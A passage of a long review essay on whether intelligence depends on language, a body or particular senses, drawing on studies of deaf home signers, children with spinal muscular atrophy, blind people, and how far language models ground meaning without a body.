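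In 2002, Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi also tested deaf and hearing people's English grammar. Deaf people who had signed from early childhood did about as well as hearing people who had grown up with a spoken language other than English. Both groups did much better than deaf people who had little language of any kind in early childhood. Learning a language early therefore seems to help people learn others later, even when the first is signed and the second is spoken.

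Nielson and Mayberry (2025), in *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*, found that the age at which people learned ASL affected how they produced real signs but not made-up ones. Late learners' difficulty therefore does not seem to come from controlling their hands.

This is better evidence for a critical period than Genie's language is. After 30 years of daily use, further practice seems unlikely to close the gap, so for some parts of grammar the loss may be permanent. For word order and everyday conversation, "sensitive period" is a better description. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* also finds differences between early and late learners, but it stresses that all its participants communicate successfully and warns against treating the differences as disorders.

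The studies are weakened because researchers often cannot establish what language a person had before. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out that many deaf people know some of the spoken language around them, so a supposed late first language may really be a second one. Goico and Horton add that the studies often do not report whether participants used home sign as children. If many did, the studies may underestimate the effects on a child of having no system at all.

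### Exact numbers

Some Amazonian peoples have no words for large exact numbers, and their adults have trouble matching large sets. They also rarely need to count, so the cause could be their way of life rather than their language. Home signers in Nicaragua, by contrast, live among people who count and use money every day. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four home signers aged 20 to 29, all of whom had jobs and earned money.

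They compared the home signers with four hearing Nicaraguans who had not gone to school and with two deaf users of ASL. Experimenters can easily mistake a misunderstood instruction for a missing concept, so they explained the tasks to the ASL users with the same gestures they had used for the home signers. In one task, participants saw a card and showed how many things were on it. In others, they had to match a number of poker chips, or of knocks on the fist. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

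| Task | Home signers | Unschooled hearing adults | Deaf ASL users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one to three items | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Matching more than three items | 33 | 91 | 94 |
| More than three items on a card, seen for 1–2 seconds | 31 | 34 | 50 |

When nobody had time to count, the home signers did about as well as the hearing adults. With unlimited time, the others counted and did well, but the home signers were right on only 44% of the cards with more than three items. Their wrong answers were usually close to the right number. For example, one held up nine fingers to describe a pen of ten sheep.

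They did understand that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put objects in a box, showed their number on her fingers, and then changed the contents or merely stirred them. After stirring and other changes that left the number the same, the home signers repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When she removed one object or doubled the number, they never repeated it, and they nearly always changed their answer in the right direction. But they lacked a reliable way to find the new number. When they could see the chips, they sometimes matched them against their fingers, but they did not think of lining up one row of chips against the other.

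Yet all four could recognise money and compare the values of notes and coins. Three did better than chance on every money task, including judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note. They had learned this from using money, but had not learned numbers they could apply to sheep or knocks.

Spaepen and colleagues leave open what was missing. It might have been the memorised list "one, two, three", some other feature of language, or any reliable set of symbols, such as tally marks. Some evidence from the Tsimane' of Bolivia points to the list. Tsimane' adults differ widely in how far they can count, and they match sets correctly only as high as they can count.

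*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who learned their first language late had difficulty even with the smallest sets, which infants and many animals can keep track of. The adult home signers made few mistakes with such sets, so the children's difficulty may have been a delay rather than a permanent impairment.

### Understanding that other people can be wrong

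To test whether children understand false beliefs, psychologists tell a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out. They then ask where Maxi will look for it. In the original 1983 experiments, none of the three-year-olds reliably gave the right answer, but 86% of those between six and nine did. Begby reports that when Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a similar test in 1995 to deaf children of hearing parents, aged between 8 and 13 and of normal intelligence, 65% failed.

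Deaf children who learned to sign late might have failed tests of understanding other people's thoughts because they did not follow the story. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal therefore used pictures of what a character was thinking. Late signers still did worse than deaf children who had signed from birth, even after accounting for grammar, spatial ability and self-control.

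Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, showed signers in Nicaragua a story in pictures and asked them to choose the ending. First-cohort signers were by then adults with many years of social life, but they rarely used signs for thinking or knowing and generally failed the test. Second-cohort signers used more of these signs and did better. Two years later, some first-cohort adults had begun to use such signs, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved too. Practice with the test might have helped, but it does not explain why the improvement accompanied the growth in language. If there is a sensitive period for this ability, it had not ended by early adulthood.

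Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tried to remove almost all language from the false-belief test. They tested four home signers, six first-cohort signers and eight hearing adults with little or no schooling. Each participant chose the best of three plates of cookies, and everyone chose the plate with four. When they tried to eat one, they found the cookies on that plate were ceramic. Participants then had to predict which plate somebody else would choose. The home signers did worse than both other groups, though some people in those groups also failed.

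The same home signers did well on related tasks that did not involve beliefs. They knew what a person across the table could see, and were about as good as the others at choosing a picture of how a toy truck looked from that person's side. They also knew that a photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after someone had replaced the duck itself with a truck. So they could keep in mind how something looked to another person and a situation that no longer existed.

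Coppola also took part in the number study, and both studies tested three men and one woman. The second group was aged 26 to 35, as the first group would have been six years later. The two studies may therefore have tested the same four people. If so, the evidence about adult home signers comes from fewer people than it seems to.

### What the tests may miss

Begby argues that psychologists rely too much on false-belief tests. Home signers hold jobs, have friends and coordinate with other people every day, and he doubts that anyone could do this without a good grasp of what others think. He thinks researchers who get a surprising result should doubt the test before they announce a serious and stigmatising defect. The hearing adults who failed the cookie task are evidence for his view, since they had spoken Spanish all their lives. The test results are also harder to interpret because, according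 to *False belief understanding in deaf children*, children between 6 and 24 months old seem to expect people to act on false beliefs when researchers measure only where the children look.

Some studies also have more obvious flaws. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes one in which hearing participants did better than deaf young adults on every task. But the researchers had included people who got the control questions wrong, and the test was probably in writing, which many deaf people find harder to read than hearing people do.

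These criticisms make it unlikely that home signers are unable to understand other people's minds, but they do not explain why groups who took the same test got different results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of sentences such as "Sally thinks that..." predicted their results even on tests with almost no words. A reasonable conclusion is that people can learn to deal with others from experience alone, but that language helps them work out explicitly what someone with a mistaken belief will do.

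Reasoning without words is affected much less. The home signers in the number study could mentally rotate shapes as well as their hearing siblings and friends. But spatial thinking may depend partly on language. *Shusterman's Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication* (Drake, 2010) describes research on navigation by Nicaraguan signers, which concluded that some spatial abilities depend on learning the language for them.

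Vygotsky's theory also predicts trouble with planning and self-control in children who learn language late. In 2017, Matthew Hall and colleagues found that, according to parents, deaf children who had signed from birth had no more such trouble than hearing children, while deaf children with cochlear implants and no early sign language had more. Deafness alone is therefore not the cause, but late language may be. These findings have led researchers to call more urgently for early access to signing.

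### What each side can take from deaf children

These findings support Chollet's side because they are evidence that an ordinary brain and body in a busy, affectionate environment are not enough for some basic concepts. The home signers had fingers, things to count and reasons to count them, but none of them invented counting. Henrich would expect this, since he thinks most useful knowledge is beyond what one person could invent. The false-belief results fit Heyes's prediction that people learn about minds partly from talk about them, though Begby's criticisms weaken this support.

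This evidence supports Yudkowsky's side at least as much as Chollet's. The losses were limited to specific abilities, and the adults who later learned signs that refer to thinking also began to understand false beliefs, so they had kept the ability to learn. Deaf children of signing parents also show that children can learn language without hearing. A community can therefore make its contribution to intelligence through the hands and eyes, which counts against Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on particular senses.

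It is harder to say which side the structure in home sign supports. Children put more structure into their language than they receive from others, so culture cannot be the source of all of it. But if they do this using inherited expectations about how people communicate, human learning is less general than Yudkowsky's comparison with Laplace's rule suggests, and a machine without those expectations might need far more data to learn the same thing.

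## People born without sight, hearing or limbs

Deafness tests Chollet's claim for only one sense, and he thought particular ways of moving mattered too. If he was right, people who have never been able to see, crawl or grasp should reason less well than others, even when they grow up in attentive families.

### Children who never crawl

Babies who can move about do better on several tests of spatial understanding. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews experiments on a mistake babies make, which is to look for a toy in its old hiding place, as Piaget's daughter did with a toy parrot. At eight and a half months, babies who could crawl or had used a baby walker did better in these experiments than babies of the same age who had done neither. Practice also seems to matter. Among babies of seven and a half months, those who had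 been moving about for less than four weeks did no better than those who could not move about.

A baby whose brain matures quickly might both crawl early and search well, without one causing the other. The results from babies with walkers are partial evidence against this explanation, because walkers let babies move about before they can crawl, but parents chose which babies had one. Starting to move about late may also matter little in the long run. Oudgenoeg-Paz and her colleagues found that the age at which children began to walk did not predict their spatial memory at four and six, but how much they explored did. But another study linked early movement to better visual and spatial memory far into adulthood.

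Children with spinal muscular atrophy provide a stronger test. This genetic disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves the senses intact. Children with type 1 never sit without support, those with type 2 can sit but never crawl or walk, and those with type 3 learn to walk. James Rivière and his colleagues ran three experiments with type 2 toddlers, none of whom had even driven a powered wheelchair. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of children and adults. The table combines Rivière's experiments with some of the studies in that review.

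| Children with the disease | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with type 2, about 2½ years old | Finding an object under a cup after someone turned the tray halfway round | As good as healthy children |
| 14 with type 2, about 2½ years old | Finding an object that someone had moved out of sight among three places | Better than healthy children |
| 12 with type 2, about 2¾ years old | Understanding and using French words such as those for "behind" and "in front of" | Equal understanding, better use |
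| 96 with types 1 to 3, aged 6 to 18 | Pattern puzzles | Average IQ of 110 |
| 57 with types 2 and 3, about 9 years old | Wechsler test | 83% normal or above, 3% with mild intellectual disability |
| 22 with type 1, aged 3 to 11 | Pattern puzzles, answered "yes" or "no" | Median IQ of 120 |
| 20 with type 1, about 3 years old, on new treatments | Developmental and intelligence tests | 11 scored below 85 |

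Muscle weakness may have helped the toddlers who outdid healthy children at finding a moved object. Healthy toddlers often reach impulsively for the wrong place, and Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, point out that weak muscles could hold back such a reach. But Rivière's toddlers were slow to reach only on the first trial, which suggests that they were also looking more carefully. Their skill with spatial words may come from having to tell somebody exactly where a toy is when they cannot fetch it themselves.

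Type 2 children can still use their hands, so Piaget could reply that they have most of the actions his theory requires. Type 1 children have far fewer. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) covers the 22 type 1 children in the table, who attended a clinic in Milan. Most intelligence tests require a child to speak, point or handle things. At this clinic, the examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn and the child signalled "yes" or "no", if necessary with only the eyes or eyebrows. The ten children who had never been able to hold up their heads scored as well as the others. The 13 who also took a grammar test understood sentences normally.

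These 22 were a favourable sample of the 74 children with type 1 who came to the clinic. Zappa and colleagues left out children in unstable health and those with no clear signal for "yes" and "no", and some records were incomplete. An examiner who knows the right answer might also reveal it by pausing. The scores therefore cannot show how intelligent such children are on average, but they are good evidence that a child can learn to reason with hardly any crawling, grasping or speech.

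The low scores of the treated children are harder to interpret. Gnazzo and colleagues give three possible reasons for poor results: the missing protein may harm the brain directly, the tests may require movements the children cannot make, or the children may have had too little chance to explore and meet others. Only the last would support Chollet. Children treated before they have symptoms tend to do better, but this does not show which explanation is right, because early treatment could protect both the brain and the ability to move.

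Some researchers have suggested that immobility can even speed up language development. In *motor impairment and language*, a message to a mailing list, Woll (1999) describes ten toddlers with the disease. Their vocabulary was about average, but eight were in the top quarter for their age in their use of word endings. Six were in the top tenth for mistakes such as "goed", which show that a child has found a rule and is applying it too widely. Woll and Sieratzki (2002) suggest in *Toddling into language*, the published version of the study, that these children work out grammar while other toddlers are busy with the physical world. However, the sample was small, and Gnazzo and colleagues describe a more recent group of 16 children, 73% of whom had a disorder of spoken language.

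There is less evidence about children born without limbs. Kopp and Shaperman (1973), in *Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy*, describe a boy with no arms or legs who explored by looking, listening, and batting and rolling things with his head and trunk. He received an artificial arm at two and a half. Over the following year, he scored at or near the normal level for his age on most intelligence tests. Mano, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Characteristics in Children With Congenital Unilateral Upper Limb Deficiencies*, found an average IQ of 99.7 in ten children who lacked part of one hand or arm, but they had excluded any child with an intellectual disability, so the average is weak evidence.

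### Actions that a person has never performed

If concepts reuse the brain's systems for sensing and moving, as Barsalou's theory holds, someone without hands might reason well in general but have trouble thinking about what hands do. Psychologists have tested this by showing people pictures of hands turned at various angles and asking whether each is a left or a right hand. People usually take longer when the pictured position would be awkward for their own hand, as though they were imagining moving it there.

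*Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports that a man born without arms could tell whether a pictured hand was left or right as quickly and accurately as other people. Like them, he took longer when the hand was in an awkward position. He had no hand movements to imagine, so he must have known from watching others which positions are awkward. But *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) found that people born with one hand made more mistakes than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later.

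Recognising what someone else is doing seems to depend even less on being able to do it. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without arms recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as others, but did worse when conditions made recognition difficult. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth can read other people's expressions efficiently. They may have compensated by developing unusually good visual skills, which would mean that there is more than one way to acquire the ability.

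Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, conclude that nobody needs to simulate a movement to understand it. They add that these cases leave open whether people need some sensory simulation, because a person who has never thrown a ball has seen others throw one. They therefore recommend studying concepts that belong to a single sense, such as colour, which nobody can hear or touch.

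### What blind people know about colour and seeing

In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl who had been blind since infancy. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and felt above her with her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it without exploring it. She had given "look" a meaning that made sense for someone who explores by hand.

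Blind adults also understand fine distinctions between words for seeing. Ostarek and Bottini describe a study in which Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar in meaning pairs of verbs were, using verbs such as "stare" and "glimmer", and the two groups gave extremely similar ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings mostly reflected how intense or steady something is, as in the difference between "twinkle" and "blaze". Sounds can also be intense or steady, so blind participants may have relied on what they had heard.

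Blind and sighted people differ more on colour, which leaves less room for this kind of substitution. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, and the two groups sorted animals differently by colour. Ostarek and Bottini note that blind people have to learn animals' colours from what others say, an unreliable source. For example, speakers have little reason to mention that an elephant is grey.

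In 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested what blind and sighted adults knew about the colours of particular objects and how well they understood the way colour works. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they explained why in similar ways. A banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is and a stop sign's from its purpose, while a car's is a matter of taste. The blind participants made similar judgements about objects the researchers had invented, so they were not just repeating what they had heard about particular things.

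People born blind may not know what yellow looks like, but they can reason about it, and they are missing mostly isolated facts. Language cannot be the only source of their understanding, since they have plenty of experience of objects and their purposes through touch and hearing.

### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever at age two. The illness also left her with almost no sense of smell and little sense of taste. Samuel Gridley Howe brought her to his school for the blind in Boston when she was seven. He pasted labels with raised letters on objects such as spoons and keys, and she learned to match loose labels to them.

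Itard had used a similar method with Victor, and Howe met a similar problem. Howe thought that for weeks Bridgman was only imitating him. Then she seemed to grasp that she could use the words to tell people what she was thinking, and from then on she learned eagerly. She came to read, write, do arithmetic and talk rapidly by spelling words into people's hands. Unlike Victor, she had lived with her family, who communicated with her by touch and simple gestures.

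Helen Keller fell ill in 1882, at 19 months, and lost her sight and hearing. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived five years later and began spelling words into her hand. Keller learned to copy the spellings within days, but did not understand that they were names until Sullivan spelled "water" while pumping water over her other hand. Sullivan spelled lectures and books to her for years, and Keller graduated from Radcliffe College with honours in 1904.

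*Nature's Experiments, Society's Closures* groups Keller with Victor and Genie, but her early life was different from theirs. She could see and hear for her first 19 months, and in that time she learned to walk and began to talk. She wrote in her autobiography that she kept making a sound for "water" after she had lost her other words, so she already half knew the word she learned at the pump. She had also invented dozens of gestures that her family understood. Her success shows that someone can be highly educated through touch, but not that touch alone would have been enough from birth.

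Marie Heurtin, born in France in 1885, is a better case than Keller because she was apparently deaf and blind from birth. She had no language when she entered a convent school at ten. A nun taught her a sign for a small knife that she loved, then signs for other things. She later learned to read Braille and helped to teach other deaf and blind girls. The evidence comes mainly from her teachers and visitors, and nobody can be sure that she never had any sight or hearing. Still, her case suggests that early sight and hearing were not the main reason for Keller's success.

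### Why active experience still matters

Heurtin and Keller explored with their hands, so their cases do not show that a mind could learn by receiving signals passively. The standard evidence that it could not is Held and Hein's experiment, in which the kittens that rode in a basket did not learn to guide their movements by sight. Those kittens might have just become used to doing nothing, so in 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague had each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass when they used the eye they had walked with, but not when they used the other. Being used to doing nothing would not explain this difference, because it would have made them fail with both eyes.

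Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues asked whether the riders had just been bored. Some kittens that couldn't walk around were given toy cars to watch, and others could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to perceive depth, but kittens with nothing interesting to watch did not. Learning to perceive depth may therefore depend on attention, and walking may help mainly because an animal has to watch where it is going. This could also explain how children with spinal muscular atrophy develop good spatial understanding without crawling.

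People who gain their sight late have to learn to connect what they see with what they feel. In 2011, Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five children in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth and had recently had surgery to give them sight. The children could match one block to another by touch 98% of the time and by sight 92% of the time. But when they had felt a block and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Those who took the test again did much better within days.

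Movement seems to help here as well. In 2009, Sinha and colleagues reported that three people who had recently gained their sight saw a picture of overlapping shapes as a jumble of fragments, but could pick out the shapes once the shapes moved. Some losses are permanent. Richard Le Grand and colleagues (2001) studied people born with cataracts who had surgery at two to six months of age. At least nine years later, they still had trouble distinguishing faces that differed only in the spacing of their features. This supports a critical period for a narrow visual skill, but the blind children in India had still learned to recognise objects by touch.

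### Rewired brains and extra limbs

A brain region that normally handles one sense can sometimes handle another. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that no sound reached the auditory part of the brain on one side. Nerves from the eyes grew into the unused pathway. Many cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though they were arranged in a less orderly way.

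In 2000, Sur's group tested whether such ferrets could see with this part of the brain. The researchers trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, and showed the light only to the normal half of the brain. When they later showed it to the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets still did so after the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual pathway on that side, but not after they also destroyed the auditory cortex. Ostarek and Bottini note that in people blind from birth, part of the cortex that normally serves vision responds to language instead.

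These results support Byrnes's view of the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system. But the ferrets' eyes were normal, and the ferrets did not see as sharply with the rewired half of the brain as with a normal one. A region that can switch from one ordinary sense to another might still fail to handle signals from a body unlike any the species has had.

People with extra fingers provide a closer test of whether a developing brain can learn to control an unfamiliar body. Carsten Mehring and colleagues (2019) studied a mother and son who each had a sixth finger, with its own muscles and nerves, between the thumb and index finger. Although hardly any of their ancestors had such a finger, their brains had learned to move it independently, and they could do some tasks with one hand that other people need two hands to do.

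Adults can also learn to control artificial limbs. The designer Dani Clode made a robotic thumb that people wear beside the little finger and move by pressing with their toes. In 2021, Paulina Kieliba, Clode and colleagues found that people who used it for five days could build a tower of blocks with it while doing arithmetic. In a later test, 98% of 596 people aged 3 to 96 managed to move objects with it in the first minute. Jennifer Collinger and colleagues (2013) implanted electrodes in the brain of a paralysed woman, who learned over 13 weeks to move a robotic arm and hand in seven independent ways.

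These successes make Chollet's prediction about a human brain in an octopus less convincing but do not refute it. The adults had already learned to control an ordinary body, and each device added only one limb. Even the mother and son had otherwise ordinary hands.

### No particular sense, or no sense at all

The evidence that intelligence needs no particular sensorimotor modality (a channel through which an agent senses or acts) does not show that it can do without all of them, just as a person can live without meat or without bread, but not without food. Bridgman had touch, and the children in Milan could see and hear.

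No human case can settle whether a mind could develop without any such channel. A child who could sense nothing could not learn from other people, and researchers could not tell what a child had learned if the child could not act at all. Zappa and colleagues had to leave out children who could not signal "yes" or "no", though their results would matter most here.

Adults who lose nearly all movement are easier to study, but their cases test a different claim. A stroke at 43 left the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby able to do little except blink one eye. He composed a book in his head and dictated it by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. His case is strong evidence that an adult can keep thinking well with very little movement. But he had learned to think and write with an ordinary body, and he could still see and hear.

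## Language models and other machines without bodies

A language model learns by predicting text, and the simplest kind receives and produces only text. It has no sight, hearing, touch or movement, and nobody could raise a child that way to find out whether it learned to think. Such a model is almost the opposite of a feral child, because it has no body or surroundings but is trained on far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. If it reasons well, that is good evidence that intelligence doesn't need a body, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need other people.

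### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a language model's words can mean anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, writing about programs that follow explicit rules, asked how symbols could have a meaning of their own, without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example was a learner with nothing but a Chinese dictionary, who can never get from words to things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of SHRDLU, a 1968 program that could obey commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a virtual world. "Red" stood for a property of the blocks only because a programmer had connected the two.

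Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses. A system would tie its symbol for a horse to stored impressions of how horses look and to the features that distinguish horses from other animals. He expected neural networks to be good at finding such features, so he did not think machines were bound to fail.

A language model is a neural network, usually one that learns from text rather than from the things the text describes. It turns each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjusts its settings when it predicts the next word badly. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. These vectors are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols because they reflect patterns in how people write. Still, the model only connects text to more text, so it too seems unable to connect words to the things they refer to.

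In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that a language model, or any other system, can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, but Bender and Koller hold that it doesn't understand them.

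They have two arguments, and the first rests on a definition. As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains, they define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

In this argument, meaning is the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus receives only the expressions, so by this definition it would not have learned meaning even if all its replies were perfect. No performance by a machine could therefore count against the argument.

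The second argument, as Guerzhoy (2024) describes it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, predicts that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. For example, if one of the castaways asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, the octopus would not know what coconuts are like or what a catapult has to do. This prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions.

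*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) interprets the octopus differently, as perhaps lacking agency more than understanding. People talk because they want something, whereas a language model replies when prompted but has no plans of its own. Engineers can partly make up for this by running a model in a loop, as Spinelli and Martins did when GPT-5.1 chose each movement of their robot, though people still set the goal.

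### Whether text can connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can connect words to things in the world, not only to other words. They point out that "grounding" has several meanings. A system might link the word "dog" to actual dogs, to a mental image of a dog, to other words, to facts in a database, or to whatever two speakers have agreed to call a dog. Only the link to actual dogs solves Harnad's problem. A mental image is another state inside the system, and someone would still have to explain what makes it an image of dogs. They therefore reject Harnad's solution and conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

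They look for the link in a system's history, as many philosophers do when explaining representation in animals. On this view, a honeybee's dance is about the location of flowers because earlier dances led other bees to flowers, which is part of why bees dance as they do today. Language models can acquire a similar history when people rate their answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If raters prefer true statements about Paris, facts about Paris have helped shape the model's internal states.

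This account of how text could refer to things is reasonable but limited. Raters can also prefer an answer because it is polite or confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding does at least remove one reason for thinking that a system without a body could never understand.

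Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that models do not solve the grounding problem but get around it. People have already connected words to snow and to Paris by seeing, touching and travelling, and by holding one another to account for what they say. A model learns patterns in the text these people write. Any connection between its internal states and Paris therefore depends on other people, whether they wrote about the city or rated the model's answers.

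Their formal framework compares two routes from a question h to a set of statements about the world. On one, a well-informed person consults reliable sources and draws conclusions. On the other, a model produces text and a person interprets it. The model succeeds if its statements are all among the person's:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a refund that the airline's policy did not allow. Floridi and colleagues think language models are bound to make such errors because they cannot check a likely sentence against the world.

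This standard is useful for judging a chatbot but awkward for new discoveries. Suppose a model proves a theorem that nobody has proved. If an ideally well-informed person could have derived it from existing books, nearly any correct proof would count as a human conclusion. If not, a correct proof would count as a failure.

Floridi and colleagues also apply their argument to robots. In their view, a camera gives a machine only digital representations, which are no substitute for people's experience of the world. But when a person sees snow, the brain also receives only signals, and a machine could learn what its own signals are about in the same way as O'Regan and Noë's engineers. The argument against robots therefore depends on the claim that people have a kind of experience that machines lack. If that claim is right, a body and a childhood would not be enough to ground a machine's words,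 so the argument offers little support for Chollet. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether a much richer connection between senses and movement could one day provide real grounding.

Their account of where models get their knowledge is more persuasive, and Harnad has come to a similar view. He suggests in *Language writ large* that models perform so well without senses partly because human language, in very large amounts, has built-in constraints. People who live in the same world write about it in consistent ways, and a model can learn this consistency.

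### What models learn about smells, colours and movements

If bodily experience gives concepts something that text cannot, language models should differ from people in measurable ways. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that without such differences there would be little reason to think grounding matters here. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported the largest comparison of this kind in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

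Xu and colleagues used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings were for general features, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is and how easy it is to imagine. Others were for how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with a particular part of the body. For example, participants rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The table gives the number of features for which there was no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

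| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Text therefore seems to carry much of what people feel about things, less of how they sense them, and least of how they move when they interact with them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. A shortage of text would be much easier to fix than the lack of a body.

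Images seem to have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision. How closely a feature relates to vision explained about 70% of the variation in these gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that the match with people's visual ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the words exactly as people did. But nobody trained the same model both with and without images, and GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, though the companies publish little about how they train their models.

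Other results make the benefit of images less certain. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models' knowledge of the senses and found no clear advantage for those that had learned from images. They did especially badly on colour and shape, which they should have learned from images. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which can process images, and found that its ratings of how visual things are had a slightly negative correlation with people's.

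Wu and colleagues then trained this model further on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. The similarity between its overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised the score on English words to 0.58 and also improved the model's ratings of movement. So a model without a body can learn to describe bodily experience much as people do from a modest amount of extra human data.

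It is unclear what the model learned from this. It may already have had the knowledge and only needed to learn how to express it as ratings, which would explain why training in one language helped in another. But when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge, its ratings hardly improved. So what a model seems to know depends partly on how researchers ask. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports something similar for abstract concepts. When 21 models listed the properties of such concepts, their lists differed greatly and consistently from people's, but their ratings were much closer to people's.

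These studies all measure how similar a model is to people, not how intelligent it is. A model could misjudge how much people use their feet in gardening and still plan a garden, just as blind adults can reason well about colour without knowing that bananas are yellow. The results do support a weaker form of Barsalou's theory, in which human concepts contain something from the senses that text only partly conveys. Qiu (2025), by contrast, argues that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, and reports that the models' concepts match patterns of activity in the human brain. Both views could be right, since a concept learned from text could share most of its structure with a human one and still lack some sensory detail. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people also acquire some concepts from language alone.

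### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Results on difficult problems are better evidence about reasoning. The research institute Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

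Astra's score is strong evidence that a system can reason well about abstract matters without a body of its own. But text leaves out less of mathematics than of any other subject. A written proof is complete in a way that a description of riding a bicycle is not, and mathematicians have written down their methods for centuries. Supporters of embodiment could also say that people first formed the ideas of number and space by moving and handling things, and that Astra started from those ideas. The score leaves open whether mathematics could have developed without bodies.

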